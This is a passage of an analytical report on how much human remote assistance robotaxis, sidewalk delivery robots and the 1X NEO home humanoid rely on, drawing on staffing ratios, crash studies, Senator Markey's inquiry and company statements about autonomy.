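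An outsider can't calculate the request rate from these figures without also knowing how busy the assistants are and how long each request takes. If assistants are busy half the time and a request takes 30 seconds, each handles 60 an hour, which works out to one request for every 5.7 miles the fleet drives. If they are busy a fifth of the time and a request takes two minutes, each handles six an hour, or one request for every 57 miles. Both guesses fit Waymo's figures, but the resulting rates differ by a factor of ten. Neither rate includes requests that the software resolves before an assistant replies.

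The figure of 70 is the number of remote assistants on duty at one time. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* states that Waymo employs only 70, but keeping 70 people at their desks around the clock takes about 294 full-time workers on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and training. The article also reports that each Waymo depot has about 70 staff, who park, charge, repair and clean the cars. Most of them are not human fallback in the sense used here, but their numbers show that remote assistance is a small part of the human work behind the service.

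### Newer figures for a larger fleet

Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report of roughly 4,000 cars in October, with 8,000 planned for the end of 2026. Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars in November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of its assistants. A Jalopnik article that puts the fleet at more than 3,800 cars repeats the figure of 70, but that is the February number. If 70 people still covered 4,500 cars, each would have about 64, and the work per car would have fallen by a third in nine months. If Waymo had kept its February ratio, it would need about 105 people on duty, and the remote work would have grown in step with the fleet. An unchanged count would favor the scaffolding view, while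 a count near 105 would be evidence against it. A new figure from Waymo would therefore be more informative than any calculation from the old ones.

The weekly mileage in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) is almost certainly out of date. The article reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in September but only about two million driverless miles a week, half the figure Waymo gave in February. Waymo's published total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271 million at the end of June 2026, close to four million a week. The second total also includes Atlanta, but one city could not account for the gap between that rate and Infobae's figure.

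### Whether the cars need less help than before

In its letter, Waymo claimed that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected the rate to keep falling. It gave no rate for any year and classed the data as a trade secret. Outsiders have only one staffing figure, from a single month, so they cannot check the trend.

The claim is plausible, partly because mileage grew so fast. Waymo drove three times as many driverless miles in 2025 as in 2024. If requests per mile had stayed the same, the number of requests would also have tripled, as would the staff needed to answer them at the same speed. But Waymo wrote only that requests do not grow "in a 1-1 ratio" with miles, which would be true even if miles tripled and requests doubled. The total would have held steady in 2025 only if requests per mile had fallen by two-thirds from the year before.

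A lower rate could also have causes other than better software. The cars send some requests when they could safely proceed alone, so Waymo can reduce the count by having them send fewer of these. Adding freeway routes would also lower the rate per mile if cars send fewer requests per mile on freeways than in city traffic, even if they handled each street exactly as before. A convincing test would follow the same streets over several years, separate the requests that people answered from those the software resolved alone, and count the times a car should have requested help but did not.

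Waymo has the data for such a test. It told the senator that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to plan its staffing. It withholds the figures on the grounds that competitors could use them to gauge its engineering progress. This is true, but the figures would be informative to everyone else for the same reason.

Waymo's letter takes up half of the scaffolding view: the company expects each car to need less help, but does not forecast an end to remote assistance. It wrote that it "will maintain a mix of local and international" assistance functions as it expands around the world, and that staffing will change as the request rate falls. Like Tesla, Waymo was writing to a senator, and it had reason both to play down how much its cars depend on people and to promise American jobs. Its statements are a better guide to its plans for the next few years than to its beliefs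 about the distant future.

### Crashes per mile, with the helpers included

The newest independent comparison of Waymo with human drivers is a study by Teoh and colleagues, which IIHS released as a preprint in July 2026. They started with the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. To exclude trivial contacts, they read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. This left 159 of 736 crashes. Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had 64 of the 159, in about 50 million miles.

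That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
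| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | About 4% higher |

David Kidd, a co-author of the study, also gave 68% in his interview with NPR. Any press account that gives 65% instead does not match the study's overall result. The 65% figure may come from misreading the San Francisco result, where Waymo's crash rate was 65% of the human rate, a reduction of 35%, but this is only a guess.

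The mix of cities explains almost none of the gap between Waymo's pooled crash rate and the human rate. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix, and a smaller share in Los Angeles, than the human drivers did. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there accounts for this difference and gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer. Austin had too few crashes to show much either way. Waymo had two there, and about two would be expected at the human rate.

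The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Domonoske notes that many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professionals or with people driving well. The result of 81% fewer injury crashes per mile also calls for caution because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were there to get hurt. The data end before Waymo reached most of its present cities or offered freeway rides.

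In more recent figures, covering 271 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82% is close to the study's 81%, which is reassuring because the two used different methods, although both rely on Waymo for the mileage.

All of these results describe cars that had remote assistants on call. Teoh and colleagues point out that Waymo uses remote assistance and that the federal data do not distinguish it from remote operation. The database lists the operator as "none" for every Waymo driverless crash, whether or not an assistant was advising the car at the time, so no one can use it to compare miles driven with and without help.

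Waymo's software probably deserves most of the credit for avoiding collisions, since a remote assistant who needs seconds to reply can't brake for a child. Assistants could still add to the crash count by approving a bad path, or reduce it by freeing a stuck car before someone runs into it. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. Most of those cars were probably waiting in traffic, but a robotaxi stranded in a live lane can be hit in the same way. The record is good evidence for running these cars without a driver while people are available to help, but it can't show how the cars would do without those people.

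Crash rates also leave out much of the assistants' work. They don't include the blocked intersection in Los Angeles, the Waymos that stalled in San Francisco during a blackout, or those that passed stopped school buses, unless a car hit something. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, has similarly complained that the safety dashboards companies publish can play down rare cases and traffic jams. A fleet could keep its excellent crash rate while its cars blocked more intersections every month, and the assistants answering the cars' requests would notice first.

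## Remote staffing at other driverless fleets

Other companies, like Waymo, keep their request rates secret. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and none would give a number. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), released one in 2023, but it no longer carries passengers. To judge how much other fleets depend on people, outsiders have to use staffing ratios and what the companies let their remote staff do.

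### Seven companies and 14 questions

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent the same 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff helped, where they were located and what qualifications they had, and he also asked about communication delays and cybersecurity. All seven replied by late March, and his staff asked follow-up questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) presents the findings. His office said in a March 31 press release that he was working on legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

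The companies avoided the question about frequency in different ways. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and offered the senator a private briefing. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities and ride services, argued that publishing its rate could mislead people because the rate changes too quickly to be informative and companies don't measure it in a standard way. Nuro, which supplies driving software to carmakers and ride services, warned that details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. Tesla and Waymo cited trade secrets. Motional gave only the share of remote interactions that involved unusual static obstacles, not the total number of interactions. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with NHTSA, and it does not ask the agency to keep the narratives in them confidential.

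Markey said that companies that promise to eliminate human error should tell the public how often their cars rely on human guidance. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and wrote that the missing figures raise questions about how autonomous the cars are.

May Mobility is right that companies' request counts may not be comparable, since one company might count every request its cars send and another only those that a person answers. A regulator could solve that problem by writing a shared definition. Nuro's security argument is reasonable for details of its network but much weaker for an average request rate, which would hardly help an intruder break in.

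Markey's inference is also too strong, because some cars request a second opinion even when they could safely proceed without one. Two figures would be more informative: the share of requests that a person answered, and the share of those answers that changed what the car did. Markey asked for something close to the second, but the companies withheld that too.

### Where the staff work and how long messages take

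The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave the senator's staff.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | Several US centers | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
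| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | US centers | 200 ms |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path; direct the car to move or stop | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |

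Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff hold no US driver's license. Motional made an exception for a few people who could not get a license because of a physical disability.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the variation in delays a serious safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Delay therefore matters most at Tesla, which gave no figure for its own delay and is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars in service.

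The other figures are hard to rank because some are averages, some are worst cases, and Motional reports each direction separately. Motional appears to have the slowest ordinary connection in one direction, at 300 milliseconds, but its round trip of 380 milliseconds is shorter than Nuro's if Nuro's 200 milliseconds applies each way, for a total of 400.

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In response, his staff cited a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The case shows that the software's check on human advice can fail, but not how often. Markey's staff asked whether the assistant had a US license or was looking at an outdated image, but did not answer either question.

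### Who is watching

The companies agree that their remote staff advise, but their letters are less clear about whether staff also watch the cars. Zoox wrote that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" but also that its staff are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Nuro referred to remote assistants who "supervise vehicles". Both companies may mean that staff can see each car's status on a map, not that they watch the road. This matters when a car hasn't detected that it is in trouble, because only a person watching live video might notice.

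May Mobility's staff mainly give permission. When the software proposes something outside its pre-approved behavior, an agent can approve it or suggest something else, and the software checks the choice again before acting. Motional's agents have somewhat more authority, since they can direct a car to move or stop near an emergency scene. But Motional's cars typically still had a human supervisor on board, according to the senator's staff, so its experience is less useful for judging what a driverless fleet needs.

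Aurora has trained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licenses, as remote assistance specialists. Its specialists cover driverless trucks day and night in 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. They average 42 hours a week, so Aurora needs four people for each desk. May Mobility's agents work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The schedules may differ because of how demanding the work is, or only because Aurora's trucks run at night. Data on how often each company's remote staff receive requests for assistance would help to explain the difference.

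### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise grounded its whole US fleet in the fall of 2023 after a violent collision. That November, *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, objected on the online forum Hacker News that the mileage figure counted how often cars started a remote session, according to Teslarati.

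Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes Vogt as saying that cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. A Cruise spokesperson confirmed that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and said there was about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Cruise largely accepted the newspaper's number but disputed its meaning. Cars often opened a session before it was clear that they needed help, for example when construction blocked the intended path, and the assistants gave directions rather than driving.

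These figures allow estimates of session length and assistant workload that the companies in the Senate inquiry made impossible. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover four to five miles. It gets help for 2% to 4% of that time, so each session lasts roughly 20 to 50 seconds. One assistant would be busy between 30% of the time (with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time) and 80% of the time (with 20 cars at 4%).

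Vogt also wrote that the rate was "low enough already that there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that having people review some situations was useful. He was defending a company in crisis and had good reason to play down the help, but the arithmetic supports his claim about cost. Halving the need for help would have saved about one assistant on duty for every 30 to 40 cars. That is about four jobs with shifts around the clock, compared with the 45 to 60 operations workers that the newspaper's ratio implies for that many cars.

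Vogt's remark suggests that a company could stop reducing human help well before none is left, even if its engineers could go further, because cleaning, charging and repairs cost more than remote help does. The scaffolding view usually assumes that the reductions will continue to zero. If a company did stop early, remote help would persist even if cars eventually stopped meeting new rare situations. A much larger fleet might give the company more reason to continue, since even one assistant per 100 cars would mean 10,000 people on duty for a million cars.

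Cruise never had the chance to test this because GM announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the considerable time and resources required (GM, 2024). GM planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving personal cars. Cruise's request rate is therefore a single reading, with no later figure to show whether it was falling.

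### Pony.ai's ratio

Pony.ai, a Chinese company with robotaxis in Beijing, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and several foreign cities, told investors in 2025 that one remote assistant could effectively monitor 20 vehicles. It later told them it was confident of reaching 30 vehicles per assistant by the end of that year.

Pony AI's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told investors in the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held in May, that remote assistants provide only high-level guidance and do not control the car. The company's earlier word, "monitor", suggests that they watch the cars, but nobody could follow live video from 30 cars closely enough to catch a developing crash, so at that ratio the assistants probably spend most of their time waiting for requests. Waymo, a competitor, told Markey that some Chinese companies do use remote driving, without naming them.

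The evidence does not support Lou's claim that this design "ensures a remote assistant cannot cause an accident through wrong input or network delay". The software may well brake for any obstacle in its path, but the Waymo school bus case shows that wrong advice can still lead to a dangerous maneuver.

The ratio of vehicles to remote assistants can rise while the number of assistants grows, if the fleet grows faster. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis in May 2026 and raised its year-end target to more than 3,500.

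| Vehicles per assistant | Assistants on duty for 1,700 cars | Assistants on duty for 3,500 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | 175 |
| 30 | 57 | 117 |
| 60 | 28 | 58 |

If Pony.ai had 30 cars per assistant in May, it would need to reach about 60 by December to avoid adding assistants. These numbers exclude ground crews. Lou said Pony.ai's rescue staff reach a car in trouble within minutes, which requires enough people spread across each city. The number of rescue staff depends on the area served as well as how often cars get stuck, so better software may reduce it more slowly than the number of remote assistants.

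Lou also told investors that learning from human driving data could never produce a safe driverless car. He said Pony.ai relies instead on reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and on a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. He was talking about ordinary driving, not the answers that remote assistants give. But if he is right, Pony.ai's cars could eventually need less help even if the software learns little from the assistants.

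### Why the published ratios don't line up

Cruise had 15 to 20 cars per assistant in 2023, Pony.ai had 20 in 2025 and Waymo had 43 in 2026. These ratios may not measure the same thing, so the increase may not show steady progress. Waymo's ratio counts its whole fleet, including parked cars. Its cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. At the same assumed speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant on duty.

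Waymo's ratio was only slightly better than Cruise's had been more than two years earlier if Cruise counted only cars in service, but much better if Cruise counted its whole fleet. Waymo's 70 staff also include its Event Response Team, which makes its ratio look worse than one that counts only assistants who answer requests from cars.

Descriptions of the job can also make staffing harder to compare. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes Waymo's 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, but Waymo says they do not monitor the cars. Taken literally, "overseeing" would mean that each agent watches about 43 cars at once for trouble.

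The ratio of cars to remote assistants also leaves out the quality of the service. A company can cover more cars with each assistant by letting the cars wait longer for an answer or keeping them off difficult streets. To show that its software needs less help, a company would have to publish the ratio with waiting times and miles driven, and keep its definitions the same from year to year.

### When nobody is free to help

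Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are overloaded, it brings in more staff, transfers sessions to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis in service. Zoox also says its cars can reach a safe stop by themselves. That may be true, but the number of cars it keeps in service still depends on having enough remote staff available.

Motional and Nuro similarly design their cars to come to a safe state if the connection fails completely. This kind of response is evidence that they need people to keep the service running, since the cars are supposed to stop safely without advice. It is weaker evidence for the view of Markey's staff, who take it as proof that the cars need timely human information in dangerous situations. Aurora likewise designs its trucks to pull off the freeway safely if a request goes unanswered. Lou said Pony.ai's cars can even drive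 normally without a network signal, which would mean they need a connection only when they require help.

A company could test such claims by publishing what its fleet did during a long network failure or the closure of a remote center. Counting how many cars finished their trips and how many stopped in a traffic lane would measure dependence on people more directly than a staffing ratio.

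## Sidewalk delivery robots and their remote pilots

Most robotaxi companies do not let remote staff steer their cars. Coco Robotics, which delivers restaurant meals in small wheeled robots, began in Los Angeles in 2020 with remote drivers and planned to hand their work to software later. Delivery robots are therefore a good test of the scaffolding view, since a company that starts with remote driving can record the decisions its software will have to learn. But the evidence is incomplete because the companies publicize deliveries and distances much more readily than staffing.

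### Why remote driving came first

Sidewalk robots are slow and light. In The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said the robots' top speed is about 5 mph. At that speed, a 200-pound robot (an assumed weight) has about 1/700 of the kinetic energy of a 4,000-pound car at 30 mph, so a driving mistake is much less likely to kill someone.

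Low speed also makes remote driving practical. A robot at 5 mph moves about half a meter in a quarter of a second, a sixth as far as a car at 30 mph. If the connection fails, the robot can stop almost anywhere except in the middle of a road, and no passengers are stranded.

The pilot doesn't have to live near the robot. In Asplund's interview *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, apparently from 2025, Rash said that Coco's software switches idle operators between orders and between countries. That would let Coco hire where wages are low, although he did not discuss pay.

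This switching also lets one person serve several robots that can't drive themselves at all. Customers take about three minutes on average to collect their food, and the slowest tenth take at least 10 to 15 minutes. If each robot spends half its time waiting, one pilot can drive two robots in turn for their entire routes, so a ratio of two robots per operator isn't evidence of autonomy.

A failed delivery rarely hurts anyone, but it costs a lot compared with the profit on an order. In a hypothetical example Singer gave Asplund, Coco earns $1 an order and refunds $50 for each failure, so two failures in 100 orders cancel the profit from all 100. An operator who rescues one stuck delivery would then save as much as 50 successful ones earn, which gives companies a reason to keep some remote staff even if the robots seldom need them.

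Sidewalk robots are already losing some of the advantages of low speed as they get faster. Coco's second-generation robot can reach 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. The newest robots from its rival Serve Robotics can reach 11 mph, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). At 13 mph, a robot has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph and covers about 1.5 meters in a quarter of a second. Remote driving is harder at that speed, and a bike lane is a worse place to stop than a sidewalk.

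### From piloting to supervision

Starship Technologies, Serve and Coco now describe their robots as mostly or fully autonomous, but the companies began with different levels of autonomy and want their remote staff to play different roles.

| Company | Fleet | What operators do | Robots per operator | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | Over 3,000 (April 2026) | Help when necessary | Unknown | About $1 per delivery in the long term |
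| Serve | Over 2,000 (December 2025) | Watch video; help at crossings and when a robot is stuck | More than one; no figure | Less labor per delivery |
| Coco | About 1,000 (apparently 2025) | Watch several robots; take over in difficult places | More than one; 10 is a hope | Autonomy, with some operators kept |

Coco has changed the most. Rash told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without any major deployments, so Coco started with piloted robots and used the growing fleet to train its autopilot. In April 2025, pilots still took control at busy intersections and construction zones (Buntz, 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*). In February 2026, the company presented its new model, Coco 2, as fully autonomous, though Jones reports that human workers still help track congested areas.

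"You're always going to have some" operators, Rash told Asplund, because a company needs someone who can act when its fleet runs into trouble. He hopes to give each operator ten robots once interventions are rare enough. If one stalled robot delayed the other orders by five minutes, he said, the service would be unusable. He also suspected that most autonomous vehicle companies have one person watching each vehicle, but Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, has 70 assistants for 3,000 cars.

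Serve Robotics announced robots capable of Level 4 operation in January 2022. In some environments they can drive without a supervisor overseeing their movement, so one person can cover several deliveries. But Serve also describes supervisors who monitor the fleet by streaming video and help at intersections. The company argues that occasional human support is quicker and cheaper to build than full autonomy, especially for safety-critical decisions. The robot brakes automatically if a supervisor's command would cause a collision.

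At the end of 2025, Serve had 380 employees. About 186 of them (49%) worked in operations, or one for roughly every 11 robots. The number of robots per supervisor on duty could be much higher or lower, because the 186 include depot staff and off-shift workers but exclude contractors. Serve's revenue for the year was $2.7 million, or about $14,500 per operations employee. Even if many of the robots arrived too late in the year to earn much, Serve needs far more deliveries per employee.

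Starship makes the strongest claim to autonomy. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* reports that the company's robots cross roads at Level 4 "without active human supervision". That is hard to reconcile with the law in Arizona, where Starship robots have worked on a university campus. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), companies there must have an agent who actively monitors each delivery robot and can take physical control of it. Either someone does monitor Starship's robots in Arizona, or the company interprets "monitors" loosely.

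Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day for over 3,000 robots. A year earlier, RoboticsTomorrow's *Starship Technologies Surpasses 8 Million Deliveries* (2025) reported the same number for about 2,000 robots. Unless each robot now makes about a third fewer crossings a day, Starship has probably reused an old figure.

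### What "99% autonomous" measures

A company can calculate an autonomy percentage by distance, time or whole trips, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a robot crosses one 10-meter-wide street on a 1 km trip. It drives itself along the sidewalk at 5 mph, then waits at the curb while an operator watches the traffic for 20 seconds and drives it across.

| Measure | Help needed | Share without help |
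|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 m of 1,000 m | 99% |
| Time | About 25 of 467 seconds | About 95% |
| Trips | Every trip | 0% |

The robot drives 99% of its distance alone, and a remote operator handles every road crossing. If the operator only approves each crossing and the software drives the robot across, the share of distance it drives alone rises to 100%, even though a human still makes the most dangerous decision of the trip.

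Real routes can have more crossings than this. Starship's totals of about 200 million crossings and 22 million kilometers average nine crossings per kilometer. RoboticsTomorrow's description of the daily crossing figure shows that it includes driveways. If each crossing were five meters wide and an operator drove all nine, people would control 4.5% of the distance. A fleet on such routes could not drive 99% of the distance autonomously if people drove every crossing, but it could if they drove only the widest street.

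Starship makes the best-known claim, that its fleet runs autonomously more than 99% of the time, according to *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a page from the market research firm Sacra. The same page gives Serve a target of under 5% "teleoperator miles", which is a share of distance rather than time. Serve's own filing would need to confirm that target. Rash's 99.9% target also accounts for speed, since he wants the software to complete its journeys at least as fast as a remote driver would, 99.9% of the time.

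A share of time is normally the stricter test, because it can include the seconds an operator spends watching traffic, but it becomes a weak test if the company counts the hours a robot spends parked. Starship Technologies' own timeline lists a total distance of 14 million km for 2024 and 20 million km for 2025. Spread over about 2,500 robots, the six million km increase is 6.6 km per robot per day, or little more than an hour of driving at a brisk walking pace. One percent of a 12-hour day is about seven minutes. If all the help came while the robot was moving, people could assist for about a tenth of its driving time and the company could still claim 99% autonomy. Starship may well exclude parked time, but the percentage means little unless readers know whether it does.

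### Learning from the pilots

A log of remote driving can pair the camera images with the pilot's steering and speed commands. Software can learn to predict those commands from the images, and each takeover marks a place where the autopilot may not have been good enough.

Coco has collected such material since 2020. *Coco Robotics taps UCLA professor to lead new physical AI research lab* (Szkutak, 2025) reports that the company set up the lab under Bolei Zhou to get more out of five years of robot data. In Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries*, Rash says that what the company learned from people in the loop has improved the robots "with every edge case". Serve also trains its models on unusual cases its fleet encounters each day.

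Coco claims more than a million miles of deliveries and Starship 22 million kilometers, but neither total separates the distance people drove from the distance the software drove, or gives the number of takeovers, so the totals don't show the size of a training set. Even a large log wouldn't prove that the pilots' work caused the improvement, because Coco 2 also has a newer onboard computer and trains in a digital copy of the city. Rash told Asplund that the biggest change since 2020 was progress in AI generally. A fair test would compare a model trained on the pilots' logs with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

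Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show what such logs can miss. On March 22 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot broke another shelter. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed to detect the glass at the same time. Hansen said that dull light had also made the glass hard for Coco's sensors to detect, but that a remote operator had decided to steer around a post and through the shelter.

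Coco had just launched a robot it called fully autonomous, so it had some reason to emphasize the operator's judgment. Still, if both accounts are right, software and a human made nearly the same mistake within three days. Remote operators who rely on a robot's cameras are a poor backup for its sensors. A model trained to copy this operator could also have learned to drive through bus shelters, unless someone removed the episode from its training data.

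Serve first responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco by telling its operators never to go through one. Neither response depended on learning from pilots. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the university, is working on an ultrasonic sensor that could detect clear glass by sound. In rare situations like this, a rule or a better sensor may help more than logs from another million miles.

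New cities bring more such situations. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun has described robots having trouble with aggressive drivers, exotic pets and the move from the West Coast to the East Coast. Trouble in a new place fits both the scaffolding view and the permanence view.

### Blocked sidewalks and who was watching

A stopped delivery robot is much safer than a car stopped in traffic, but it can still block people who cannot easily go around it. In most of the recent conflicts with pedestrians and emergency crews, the robot had stopped.

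| Date and place | What happened | Was an operator watching? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, West Hollywood | A Serve robot moved into the path of a man on a mobility scooter and stopped; he hit it | Not stated |
| September 2025, Hollywood | A Serve robot blocked a fire truck responding to a call | Not stated |
| April 2026, Hollywood | Two robots, apparently Serve's, stalled beside a medical emergency | Not stated |
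| June 2026, Chandler, Arizona | DoorDash's robot Dot entered a police SWAT scene and stayed | Nobody on site; remote role not stated |

The man on the scooter, Mark Chaney, has cerebral palsy. In The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025), Serve explains that a system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and yield to them instead put the robot in his way. The robot then sensed him nearby and stopped completely, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state". Chaney was accelerating to get around it and ran into it. The stop met the robot's own design standard for safety but caused the collision, and a remote operator would have had only moments to prevent it.

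An operator would have had more time in the Hollywood standoff. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* reports that one robot left after about half a minute, while the other stayed less than a foot from the emergency workers for about three minutes. Serve's supervisors monitor the fleet by video, so one may have seen the scene and decided to wait. The supervisor could equally have been busy with another robot.

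In Chandler, Dot drove past officers who were telling it to turn back. The police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician, and Dot left in a box truck, according to Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026). DoorDash defended the robot by saying it had "stopped and waited safely", but the police needed it to leave. A remote operator who could hear the officers and drive the robot away would have spared them the wait for a technician.

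In a lawsuit filed in Arizona in July 2026, Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, alleges that a Starship robot reversed into her in September 2023, when she was 73. The police report describes the robot knocking her down and striking her several times, according to KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026). FOX 10 Phoenix reports that her complaint also alleges that an unidentified remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. The two allegations about the operator would lead to different conclusions about the value of human help. The robot's control logs, if Starship kept them, should show which is closer to the truth.

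Cases like these don't show how often remote help fails, because people are more likely to film a robot blocking a fire truck than one that an operator steered out of the way. The public record therefore understates how often remote help works.

Some problems also need a person at the scene. Serve sends a nearby employee when a robot is damaged or its battery is too low to get home. Rash told Asplund that Coco had seen almost no vandalism, but The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes people kicking, tipping and beating delivery robots in several American cities during 2026. In Los Angeles, a passer-by named Jag Gonzalez found a robot face down and unable to right itself, and set it back on its wheels, as he had done for others before. Futurism reports that another robot in the city asked a man to press a crosswalk button, and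 he berated it instead. Companies' ratios of robots to operators don't count unpaid help from strangers like Gonzalez.

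## Home and workplace humanoids with remote operators

The remote operator of a household humanoid has to control its arms and hands among the owner's dishes and laundry, and sees inside a private home, whereas a delivery robot's operator steers a small vehicle along a sidewalk. The most prominent test of this arrangement is NEO, a 5-foot-6, 66-pound robot from the California company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) presented it as a product that would do chores by itself, with company employees helping with those it had not learned. As of early December 2026, 1X does not appear to have delivered a NEO to a customer, so the evidence comes from company statements, demonstrations and press tests.

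### How Expert Mode works

NEO costs $20,000 to buy, or $499 a month to rent with a six-month minimum, according to Merritt (2026). 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a harder chore, such as laundry, the owner can book a session with a "1X Expert".

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech overview of 1X's NEO robot, describes how an employee operates it remotely. The owner chooses a time, then grants the employee access by voice command or phone. The employee wears a virtual reality headset to see through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and control its movements. Rings of light where its ears would be change color to show that a person is in control. Unless the owner has refused, 1X then uses what the robot recorded to train its software, so that NEO should need less help with a similar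 chore next time.

1X's order page, *NEO*, describes the Expert as someone who will "remotely supervise" the robot. But under the definitions used for cars, someone who controls the robot's movements through a headset is a remote driver. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves with a headset and the app. A drop in Expert sessions would be poor evidence that NEO needs less help, because owners might be piloting it themselves or might have given up on the harder chores.

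Expert Mode also differs from robotaxi assistance in timing. A Waymo car requests help when it encounters a problem, while a NEO owner books an Expert before the chore begins. Booking ahead suits a task the robot has never learned, but it doesn't help much when NEO drops a glass during a task it normally manages. Unless 1X also keeps staff on call, the owner has to deal with the accident.

1X has a strong financial reason to reduce remote operation. In an early press test, an operator controlling NEO took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. At that speed, a load of 30 pieces takes an hour. If an operator costs $30 an hour (an assumed figure), folding one load a week would cost about $130 a month, out of the $499 monthly rent. Doing this for 10,000 robots would occupy 250 full-time operators. By comparison, a Waymo ride uses at most about 1.8 minutes of a remote assistant's time.

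1X has not set a date for ending Expert Mode. Its order page promises "basic autonomy" for early owners and more ability over time.

### The October 2025 press test

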